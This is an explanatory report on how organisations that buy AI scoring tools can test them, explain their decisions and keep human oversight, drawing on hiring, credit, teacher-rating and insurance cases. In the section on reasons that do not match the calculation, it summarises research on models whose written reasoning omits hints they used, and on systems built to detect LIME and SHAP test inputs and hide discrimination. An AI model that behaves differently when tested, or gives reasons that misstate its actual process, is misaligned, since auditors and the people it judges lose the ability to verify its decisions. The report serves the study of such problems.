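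The employer's last step is to set the cut-off, because the vendor's default or another buyer's choice can be badly wrong. Michigan had to send alerts at a score of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, while Emory could catch the same share with a cut-off of 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more patients than it expected, with no sign of this on the screen. A lower cut-off catches more cases but causes more false alarms. In a hospital, false alarms interrupt nurses, and for the employer they mean interviewing people it will not hire. The employer should confirm the result on applicants it did not use to choose the cut-off, and it would need to repeat the whole test after the vendor updates the tool.

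### The applicants nobody hired

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the supervisor jobs over a year, 272 score above the cut-off, and the employer hires 40 of them. A year later, the employer knows how those 40 did at work, but not how the other 960 would have done, because they never worked there.

The employer can therefore find out whether the people it picked were good, but not how many good applicants it turned away. If the tool unfairly marks down career breaks, the people it harms are among the 728 below the cut-off. The tool could reject every capable applicant with a career break and still have an excellent record among those the employer hired.

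Applications from before the employer had the tool help a little, because recruiters will have hired some people the tool would have scored low. But the recruiters did not choose them at random. They may have seen something in the interview that made up for a weak CV, so these people probably did better than other low scorers would have. That makes the tool look worse than it is. And if the recruiters were prejudiced against career breaks, the records contain few people who had one, and the employer can learn little about such people by testing the tool on those records. The error can go in either direction, and the employer cannot tell which from the records alone.

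A silent run has the same weakness, because recruiters still decide whom to hire. Once the tool goes live and recruiters stop considering anyone below the cut-off, the buyer no longer gets even this imperfect evidence.

The employer can recover some of the missing information by interviewing a few low scorers at random, without telling the interviewers their scores. Interviewing one in twenty of the 728 would add about 36 interviews. If nine of those people did well, that would suggest the tool had rejected about 180 promising applicants, although with such a small sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 300. An interview is also a poor substitute for a year in the job, and interviewers may share the prejudice that the employer is trying to detect. Still, an employer that does this will at least know whether it has a serious problem. A lender can do something similar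 by approving a few applicants below its cut-off, though a bad loan will cost it more than an unsuccessful interview costs an employer.

A trial by Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, shows how much a buyer can learn by having people review an AI system's decisions. In six states, Medicare uses vendors' AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a medical AI blog, reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The clinicians reversed more than half of the AI's refusals to approve. They may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the disagreement is too large to ignore, and Medicare would not have known about it if nobody had reviewed the requests the AI did not approve.

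Testing a sepsis model is easier for hospitals because patients develop sepsis whether or not the model flags them, but hospitals still can't observe every case. Wong and colleagues could identify sepsis only in patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody treated counted as no sepsis. They also followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count was available, and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and a hospital that read only the AUROC of 0.82 would not realise that the figure excludes them.

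### Too few applicants for a clear answer

The employer can run one test for discrimination without knowing how applicants later performed on the job. The test is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that they would generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact.

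Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B. The tool puts 180 people from group A (30%) and 92 from group B (23%) above the cut-off. The impact ratio is 0.23 divided by 0.30, or 0.77, so the tool appears to fail. But if four more people from group B had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

To see how far chance could have moved the result, the employer can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. The true value here is the ratio the tool would produce over a very large number of similar applicants. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio cannot go below zero but has no upper limit, and taking logarithms makes the uncertainty more even on both sides. The standard error of the logarithm is

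SE = √(1/b − 1/n_B + 1/a − 1/n_A)

where a and b are the numbers selected from groups A and B, and n_A and n_B are the numbers who applied. For this employer it comes to

SE = √(1/92 − 1/400 + 1/180 − 1/600) ≈ 0.111

The interval runs from the ratio multiplied by e^(−1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by e^(+1.96 × SE):

0.77 × e^(−0.217) ≈ 0.62  to  0.77 × e^(+0.217) ≈ 0.95

The whole interval lies below 1, so the employer has fairly good evidence that the tool's lower selection rate for group B is not just luck. But 0.8 is well inside the interval, so 1,000 applicants are too few to show whether the true ratio meets the four-fifths threshold.

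More applicants would narrow the interval, but slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. To bring the upper end down from 0.95 to 0.8, the employer would need an interval about a fifth as wide on the logarithmic scale, which takes about 26 times as many people, or 26,000 applicants in the same proportions. That figure assumes the larger group would again produce a ratio of 0.77. If 0.77 is the true ratio, a sample of 26,000 has only about an even chance of ruling out 0.8. An 80% chance would require about 53,000 applicants.

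Few employers receive 26,000 applications for one kind of job. Combining several years of applications would help only if the tool stayed the same, which the employer cannot assume. The vendor could easily reach 26,000 by combining its customers' results, but the combined ratio might not hold for this employer, which has its own applicants and cut-off. Both calculations also require knowing each applicant's group, and missing ages are already an obstacle in the Workday case.

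The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool's scores are accurate. An employer with a low ratio can defend itself under US law by showing that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. To show that, it would want evidence that high scorers do better at work, so it would again have to look at the 40 people it hired.

### How many hospitals test what they buy

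Hospitals have more outcome data than most employers, but many still do not use it to test their predictive models. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Most of these hospitals got models from the company that supplied their patient records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with better finances and those in a larger health system were more likely to test.

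*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning, the share checking all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share checking all or most of them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use.

These figures probably overstate how much proper testing hospitals do, because they rest on hospitals' own answers to broad questions. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses a survey in which respondents stated what proportion of their predictive AI had been evaluated on local data for accuracy, for bias and after implementation. A hospital that spent an afternoon comparing scores with outcomes could give the same answer as one that followed the whole procedure. The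 study of Epic's second model had sixteen authors, most of them at university medical centres, while a small rural hospital may have nobody who could do this work.

### US health-software disclosures

Facts from the vendor can save a buyer much of the work of testing a system. If a vendor discloses that it trained a model only on adults, a children's hospital doesn't have to spend months discovering that the model fails on children. US rules have recently begun requiring many health-software vendors to disclose facts like this.

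The rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, which runs a certification programme for patient records software. Certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers who supplied a predictive tool with their certified software to make 31 facts about the tool available to users by the end of 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and paid for the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, whether it used particular demographic data, and descriptions of the training and test data. The descriptions had to be in plain language. In a letter to the agency, the California Attorney General (2026) compared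 them to a nutrition label.

The requirement is about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5) proposed in December 2025 to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all of these disclosures. The final version of 26 October 2026 removed only 14 criteria but still drops the disclosures. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools to be certified. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

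ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee such tools. ONC is probably right that clinicians rarely read the disclosures, since they have no time to study training data while treating patients. But this is weak evidence about purchasing committees, which review a tool once, before anyone uses it. The FDA's review of medical devices doesn't replace the disclosures either, because it doesn't cover many of the tools inside patient records software.

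Hospitals can still follow the whole procedure above, since none of it depended on the disclosures, but they will have less information when deciding which tools to test and what to look for. From 28 December, a hospital that wants to know what data a model was trained on will have to ask the vendor, and no certification rule will require the vendor to answer.

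## Explaining decisions made with a purchased system

Local tests can show an employer how often its ranking tool is right, but a rejected applicant wants to know about her own case. The "explanation" that rules require can mean three different things, some easier for a buyer to produce than others.

A general explanation describes what data the system uses, what it predicts and what the organisation does with the result. The employer can describe its own part, such as the cut-off and who reads the applications, but it needs the vendor to explain the rest.

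Only someone who can see the system's calculation can know for certain why a person got a particular result. An employer that bought the system can pass on the vendor's one-line reason or try to estimate the reason itself.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed a result, such as that a job applicant would have passed with another year as a supervisor. A buyer can find counterfactuals without the vendor's help if the product lets it submit altered applications, because it only needs to see the resulting scores. A lender that buys scores from a credit bureau cannot do this, so it can tell an applicant that she scored 580 and needed 620, but not what would have raised her score by 40 points.

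### The Houston teachers' scores

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston school district began rating teachers partly on scores from SAS, a software company. SAS compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It divided the difference by its standard error, to allow for chance, and used the resulting index to sort teachers into five ratings. Teachers with an index of 2 or more got the top rating, and those with an index below −2 got the bottom one.

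Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and the district could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores. Its goal was to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It never came close to that goal, removing between 20% and 25% of them in each of three school years.

The teachers' union sued the Houston school district in 2014. According to Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith's opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the vendor, SAS, kept its algorithms and software secret from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to. It also conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score. The plaintiffs' expert could not reproduce the scores either,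 although he had far more access to the computer code than any teacher would get.

If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It told teachers that changing one person's information meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others. A small error could change a teacher's category, because an index of −2.01 fell in a lower category than −1.99, a difference the expert considered meaningless.

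The US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without due process, and most of the teachers had contracts that made their jobs a kind of property. Earlier rulings required that a teacher facing dismissal get enough detail to show any error in the case against her. The district had given each teacher an overview of the method, a guide to reading the teacher's reports, and a list of the students linked to that teacher.

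Smith thought this inadequate and relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had explained its general methods, but no samples remained for the controllers to retest, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. By the same reasoning, a general explanation was not enough for the teachers. Even a reason for each score would not have been enough unless the teacher could check it.

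The district objected that the teachers could not use the Constitution to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith replied that those secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public agency uses secret algorithms for high-stakes employment decisions and cannot provide due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Under that remedy, SAS could keep its method secret, while the district, as the buyer, could lose the use of what it had paid for.

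The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. One of their own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and Smith held that the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. Under his reasoning, though, the district could not dismiss teachers over scores they had no means of checking.

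Smith's May 2017 ruling only allowed the due-process claim to continue, and the two sides settled that October. The district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for firing teachers, according to *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017). The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. Because of the settlement, no higher court reviewed Smith's reasoning. Due process binds only public bodies, so a private employer with an equally secret ranking tool would not face this claim.

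### Who must explain a credit score in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires private companies to explain some automated decisions. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, and it gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the person's data, must provide this information. When one company calculates a score and another acts on it, each can say that the other should explain.

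A woman in Germany could not get a loan because of information from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA told her her credit score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) held that calculating a credit score is itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, since the bureau would have the information but no duty to share it, and the lender generally would not have it. The ruling also means that the bureau may calculate such scores only under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent.

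The same court explained what the person is entitled to in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, considered her a bad risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, and the company objected on grounds of trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also shown her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the operator's refusal. The Vienna court that later took the case saw clear signs that the company's information was false.

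The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information CK needed. He listed her personal data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. He also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", briefly and clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. A complicated system does not excuse a company from this duty. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Some buyers can produce this kind of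 explanation, called a counterfactual, without the vendor.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that this weighing must be done case by case, and that Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, points out that consumers still have no direct right to the protected details. But an official who has seen the real calculation can notice when a company's explanation is false, which CK could only suspect. In Houston, by contrast, Smith's remedy was to stop the district from using the scores, which did not require anyone to examine how they were calculated.

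These rulings are of limited help to the employer in the example. If its recruiters reject almost everyone below the cut-off, the tool's score looks much like SCHUFA's, but SCHUFA was a controller that produced its own scores. A vendor that hosts software for an employer often handles applicants' data only on the employer's instructions, which makes it a "processor" under the GDPR. The applicant would then have to ask the employer for an explanation, and the employer would have to get it from the vendor.

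The GDPR right also depends on the decision being automated, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to anyone the decision significantly affects, as the European Commission's *Article 86* sets out. The employer can describe the tool's role without the vendor's help, but if the score determined the decision, the main elements are inside the tool. The Act requires the vendor's instructions to describe what the system can provide to help explain its output, but only "where applicable". If the tool offers nothing beyond its one-line reason, the instructions may not help much.

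In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, calls for explanations that help people recognise violations of the EU AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of proper validation. A buyer that has never seen the data could not provide such an explanation. BEUC is asking for official guidelines, so its reading is not yet law.

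Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, which BEUC takes to mean that the GDPR comes first. Article 86 probably won't cover any hiring tools until December 2027, when the rules that classify them as high-risk start to apply. Those rules were postponed along with the high-risk duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone Article 86 itself beyond the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

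### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific, principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the regulation's requirement that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Regulation B also bars lenders from merely telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score, which is the only explanation a lender that buys scores can always give.

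The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that a lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, then reporting the factors on which she fell furthest short. This is easy for whoever built the score, but a lender that receives only a total from a bureau doesn't see the points, so it has to rely on the standard reasons that come with the score. The commentary adds that listing the factors that lowered an applicant's credit score does not by itself explain the refusal. The lender also has to give any other reasons it had, such as her income.

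The CFPB used to explain what this meant for AI. In 2022 it told lenders that having technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" was no excuse (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes that lenders remained responsible even when a third party supplied the model.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*) and the 2023 one (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the bureau did not dispute the content of any of the documents, and withdrew them mainly because it no longer wanted to issue guidance. The statute and the regulation still apply, so a lender that pleaded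 ignorance of its vendor's model would have to explain how it could accurately describe factors it didn't know.

### Estimating an explanation from outside

A buyer that can test the tool on invented cases can explain a decision better than by repeating what the vendor tells it. Suppose an employer's cut-off is 60, and the tool gives an applicant for a supervisor job 54, with the reason "limited experience in similar roles". She is a sales assistant who has worked for ten years in all, with a two-year break for parental leave.

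The employer resubmits her CV a few times, and it scores 54 each time. The employer then submits three altered versions. In one, her latest job title is "team leader". In another, the break is gone and her career starts two years later, so her total experience stays at ten years. The last version has both changes.

| CV | Latest job title | Career break | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | Sales assistant | Two years | 54 |
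| Title changed | Team leader | Two years | 62 |
| Break removed | Sales assistant | None | 61 |
| Both changed | Team leader | None | 65 |

Either change alone would have got her an interview, so the employer has found two counterfactuals. It can also estimate how much each feature contributed to the low score. The title is worth 8 points if she has the break and 4 if she doesn't, and the break costs 7 points or 3, depending on the title. Averaging the two figures gives

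title: (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 points

break: (7 + 3) / 2 = 5 points

Together they account for the full 11-point difference between her CV and the version with both changes. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method in game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it.

A real CV has many more features, and each one doubles the number of combinations, so twenty features would need over a million versions. Programs such as SHAP therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations. Another common program, LIME, has the system score many random variations on a case, then fits a simple formula to the results, prioritizing the variations closest to the original. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation.

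A program can search for counterfactuals too. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly because it does not require a company to reveal how its system works. If f(x) is the score for a CV x, the program looks for an altered CV x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 60

where d measures how different the two CVs are. Somebody has to choose that measure, and there is no obviously correct way to decide whether a promotion is a bigger change than a missing career break.

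The employer's choice of explanation affects what the applicant learns. If the employer tells her that a team leader's title would have been enough, she has useful advice for her next application. If it tells her that she would have passed without her career break, she can't change that, but she may have grounds to complain of sex discrimination. Both explanations are true, but the employer has a reason to prefer the first because it is less likely to lead to a complaint.

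The estimates have limits even when the employer is candid. They depend on what the employer compares her with, since "store manager" might have earned her more points than "team leader". A later career start may also make her look younger, so some of the 5 points could reflect her age. The employer also has to run the test on the version of the system that rejected her, which the vendor may since have replaced.

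### Reasons that do not match the calculation

The vendor's reason in this example was accurate but incomplete. Her job title lowered her score, but her career break lowered it by nearly as much, and the vendor's reason left out the break. A vendor may do this unintentionally, for example by limiting its product to a fixed list of reasons that has no entry for career breaks.

A reason can also come from a separate process that has little to do with the score. If a language model writes the reason, it may sound plausible without describing what affected the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model used them to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but an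 employer still should not assume that a plausible reason is the real one.

Researchers have also built explanations that mislead on purpose. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, compare a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away out of prejudice and blames their shoes. They show that a service can always give a false reason like this for a single decision. It makes the decision with a discriminatory model, then builds a harmless model that gives the same answer in that one case, and explains the harmless model instead. Someone who collects many explanations may find a contradiction between them, but Le Merrer and Trédan found that this was unlikely in practice.

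A system can also be built to fool the employer's own tests. The programs LIME and SHAP explain a system's decisions by testing it on random variations of a person's data, which often look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a system that could detect these variations. It discriminated by race when it judged real people but switched to harmless rules when it detected a test. Because the tests triggered mostly the harmless rules, LIME and SHAP produced explanations that hid the discrimination.

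Counterfactual explanations can mislead in a similar way. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and two colleagues trained models that seemed to require about equally large changes from two groups of people before approving them. But when the starting data was altered slightly, the search for counterfactuals found much smaller changes that would get one of the groups approved.

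These are demonstrations by researchers, and none found a real vendor deceiving its customers. They show that an explanation cannot prove a vendor's honesty, which is a problem for auditors too. The employer's four CVs would be harder to recognise as a test than LIME's random variations, because each could have come from a real applicant. A vendor might still notice four nearly identical CVs arriving together.

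The employer can check the vendor's reason for a low score by changing the CV and running it through the tool again. If the reason is limited experience, a CV with more relevant experience should score higher. This can expose a false reason but not an incomplete one. If a career break also lowered the score, the employer would find that out only by testing for it. An employer that finds such an effect has created evidence against itself, so its lawyers may well advise it to pass on the vendor's reason without testing.

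## Overriding and stopping a system the vendor runs

Overriding an AI system involves at least six separate powers, but rules on AI often call for human oversight as if there were only one. The vendor usually holds the two that would remove a fault such as the ranking tool's penalty for career breaks.

| Power | In the employer's case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Disregard one output** | A recruiter interviews someone who scored below the cut-off | Buyer |
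| **Reverse a decision** | The employer reopens a rejected application | Buyer, while the job is still open |
| **Change the cut-off** | The employer lowers the minimum score from 60 to 50 | Buyer, if the product has the setting |
| **Suspend use** | Recruiters shortlist without the scores | Buyer, if it can still reach the applications |
| **Restore an earlier version** | The tool goes back to how it worked before a faulty update | Vendor, unless the buyer runs the model itself |
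| **Correct the model** | The tool stops penalising career breaks | Vendor or its supplier |

The buyer can only work around a fault in the tool. If the employer lowered the cut-off to 50, the applicant with the career break, who scored 54, would get an interview, as would everyone else who scored in the 50s. But the tool would still rank her below similar applicants who had no break. The employer could instead add points by hand, but when it tested her CV, the break lowered her score by 7 points with one job title and 3 with another. Any fixed correction would therefore be too large for some people and too small for others.

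A buyer that runs a downloaded model can easily go back to an earlier version if it kept the old copy. A buyer that rents a hosted model may be able to go back until the old version's retirement date. The employer has a packaged tool and may not know that it was updated. It can only ask the vendor for corrections. The Houston school district could not correct one teacher's score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone.

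*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results over time and then retrains or redesigns the system. A buyer can monitor results but usually needs the vendor to retrain the system. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A recruiter who has to answer for a scoring rule she cannot change is in that position.

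### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which should reach hiring tools in December 2027, deals with the vendor's side of oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* says that the vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the vendor must enable the buyer's overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
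- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 requires the buyer to supply the overseers. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people to check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the buyer acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

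Human oversight can be inadequate because the vendor chooses the oversight measures. It may build them into the product, where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the buyer to carry out, or do both. Suppose the vendor's instructions tell the employer to have a trained recruiter review every rejection. The employer appoints a recruiter, who would need about 60 hours a year to review 728 rejections at five minutes each. But she sees only a score and a one-line reason, so she has little basis for disagreeing unless she reads each CV afresh. Until a regulator finds otherwise, each company can believe it has done its part, because the vendor gave the instruction and the employer has the recruiter's training certificate. A regulator might well find that the vendor had not enabled her to interpret the score.

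Article 14 also gives the buyer's staff no way to restore an earlier version or have the model corrected. It requires a way to halt the system safely, but it doesn't require anyone to have another way of handling the applications that keep arriving after the employer stops it.

### Why reviewers accept wrong results

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies, compared them with research on human oversight, and concluded that people are largely unable to do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

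*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. So if the ranking tool is more accurate than the employer's recruiters, having them review its results could well make the shortlist worse. Review may still be worthwhile if the employer accepts slightly lower average accuracy in return for catching a rare but serious error.

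Reviewers fail partly because agreeing is less work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The vendor designs the screen, so it partly determines how often a buyer's staff will overrule its product. If a recruiter can accept a rejection with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, she will probably reverse fewer rejections.

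Explanations may not help people judge when to override an AI system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. Teams that got explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The vendor's one-line reason could therefore make the employer's recruiters less critical of the system's recommendations.

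The strength of automation bias depends heavily on who is reviewing and why. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that one group followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the other (9.0% against 3.9%). The experiment measured only how people responded to advice, not whether they noticed problems the system failed to raise. In hiring, these unnoticed problems may matter more, because many recruiters never open applications below the cut-off.

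*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing work that fitted their jobs, and the few other studies that did this found much weaker bias. In the Medicare trial in Texas, clinicians also reversed more than half of the AI's refusals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually went back to ignoring them.

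So an employer with experienced recruiters has reason to hope they will do better than the online workers. But experts in these studies usually had the case in front of them. A doctor can look at the scan herself. A recruiter who is given a score of 54 and the words "limited experience in similar roles" has to open the CV, and perhaps phone the applicant, to learn anything the tool has not already taken into account. She may also get worse at judging CVs if she rarely reads one without a score. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises the same concern about pathologists, and recommends that hospitals deliberately maintain pathologists' expertise even as AI handles more of the work.

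Employers can also discourage overrides without forbidding them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several conditions for real oversight, including that overriding must not harm a reviewer's career when the organisation measures her throughput. If the employer judges recruiters by how quickly they fill jobs, they lose time with each override and get no credit for it.

### The lawsuits over nH Predict

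Two American lawsuits allege much more direct pressure. They concern nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with similar past patients. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to the same group as the insurer UnitedHealthcare and also supplied the tool to a competitor, Humana. Both insurers sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare.

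Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care, and threatened to fire employees who departed from the algorithm's estimates. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news outlet STAT that managers had set a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If that is right, staff could rarely override the tool without missing their target. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that bought naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

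No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim considered only whether the case could continue, so he had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The other two concern UnitedHealth's contract with its customers, which said that the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions on care. The plaintiffs will have to show that UnitedHealth broke that promise.

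The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend care, and of how its AI review board oversaw the tool. It does not have to provide the source code or the data behind the tool, which the judge did not consider relevant to the contract claims. She deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

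That ruling is useful to other buyers because it suggests an organisation could prove much of its human oversight without seeing inside the model. The employer in the example doesn't have its tool's source code, but it has its recruiters' targets, their performance reviews and a record of what happened to anyone who often disagreed with the scores.

Humana's position is closer to the employer's, since it got nH Predict from an outside company. The plaintiffs suing Humana allege that its employees cannot deviate from the tool and that those who do face discipline and dismissal. In August 2025, a *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to continue. According to a *Joint Status Report* (2026), the plaintiffs gave notice in April 2026 that they would subpoena naviHealth, which is not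 a defendant. Humana can be sued over how it used the tool, but the vendor holds some of the evidence about the tool.

According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, the 90% error rate often attributed to the AI in the UnitedHealth case is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 99.8%. As with the applicants an employer doesn't hire, nobody knows how the unexamined cases would have turned out.

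Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited an even higher figure in a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare. Government inspectors had found that the company reversed 99.7% of its denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities when patients appealed. The reversals show that having people make the final decision, as insurers told the subcommittee they did, is not enough to ensure that the decision will be upheld on appeal. They do not show what part, if any, software played in the denials. The subcommittee had also documented ways insurers' employees may have been under pressure to follow a machine's recommendations.

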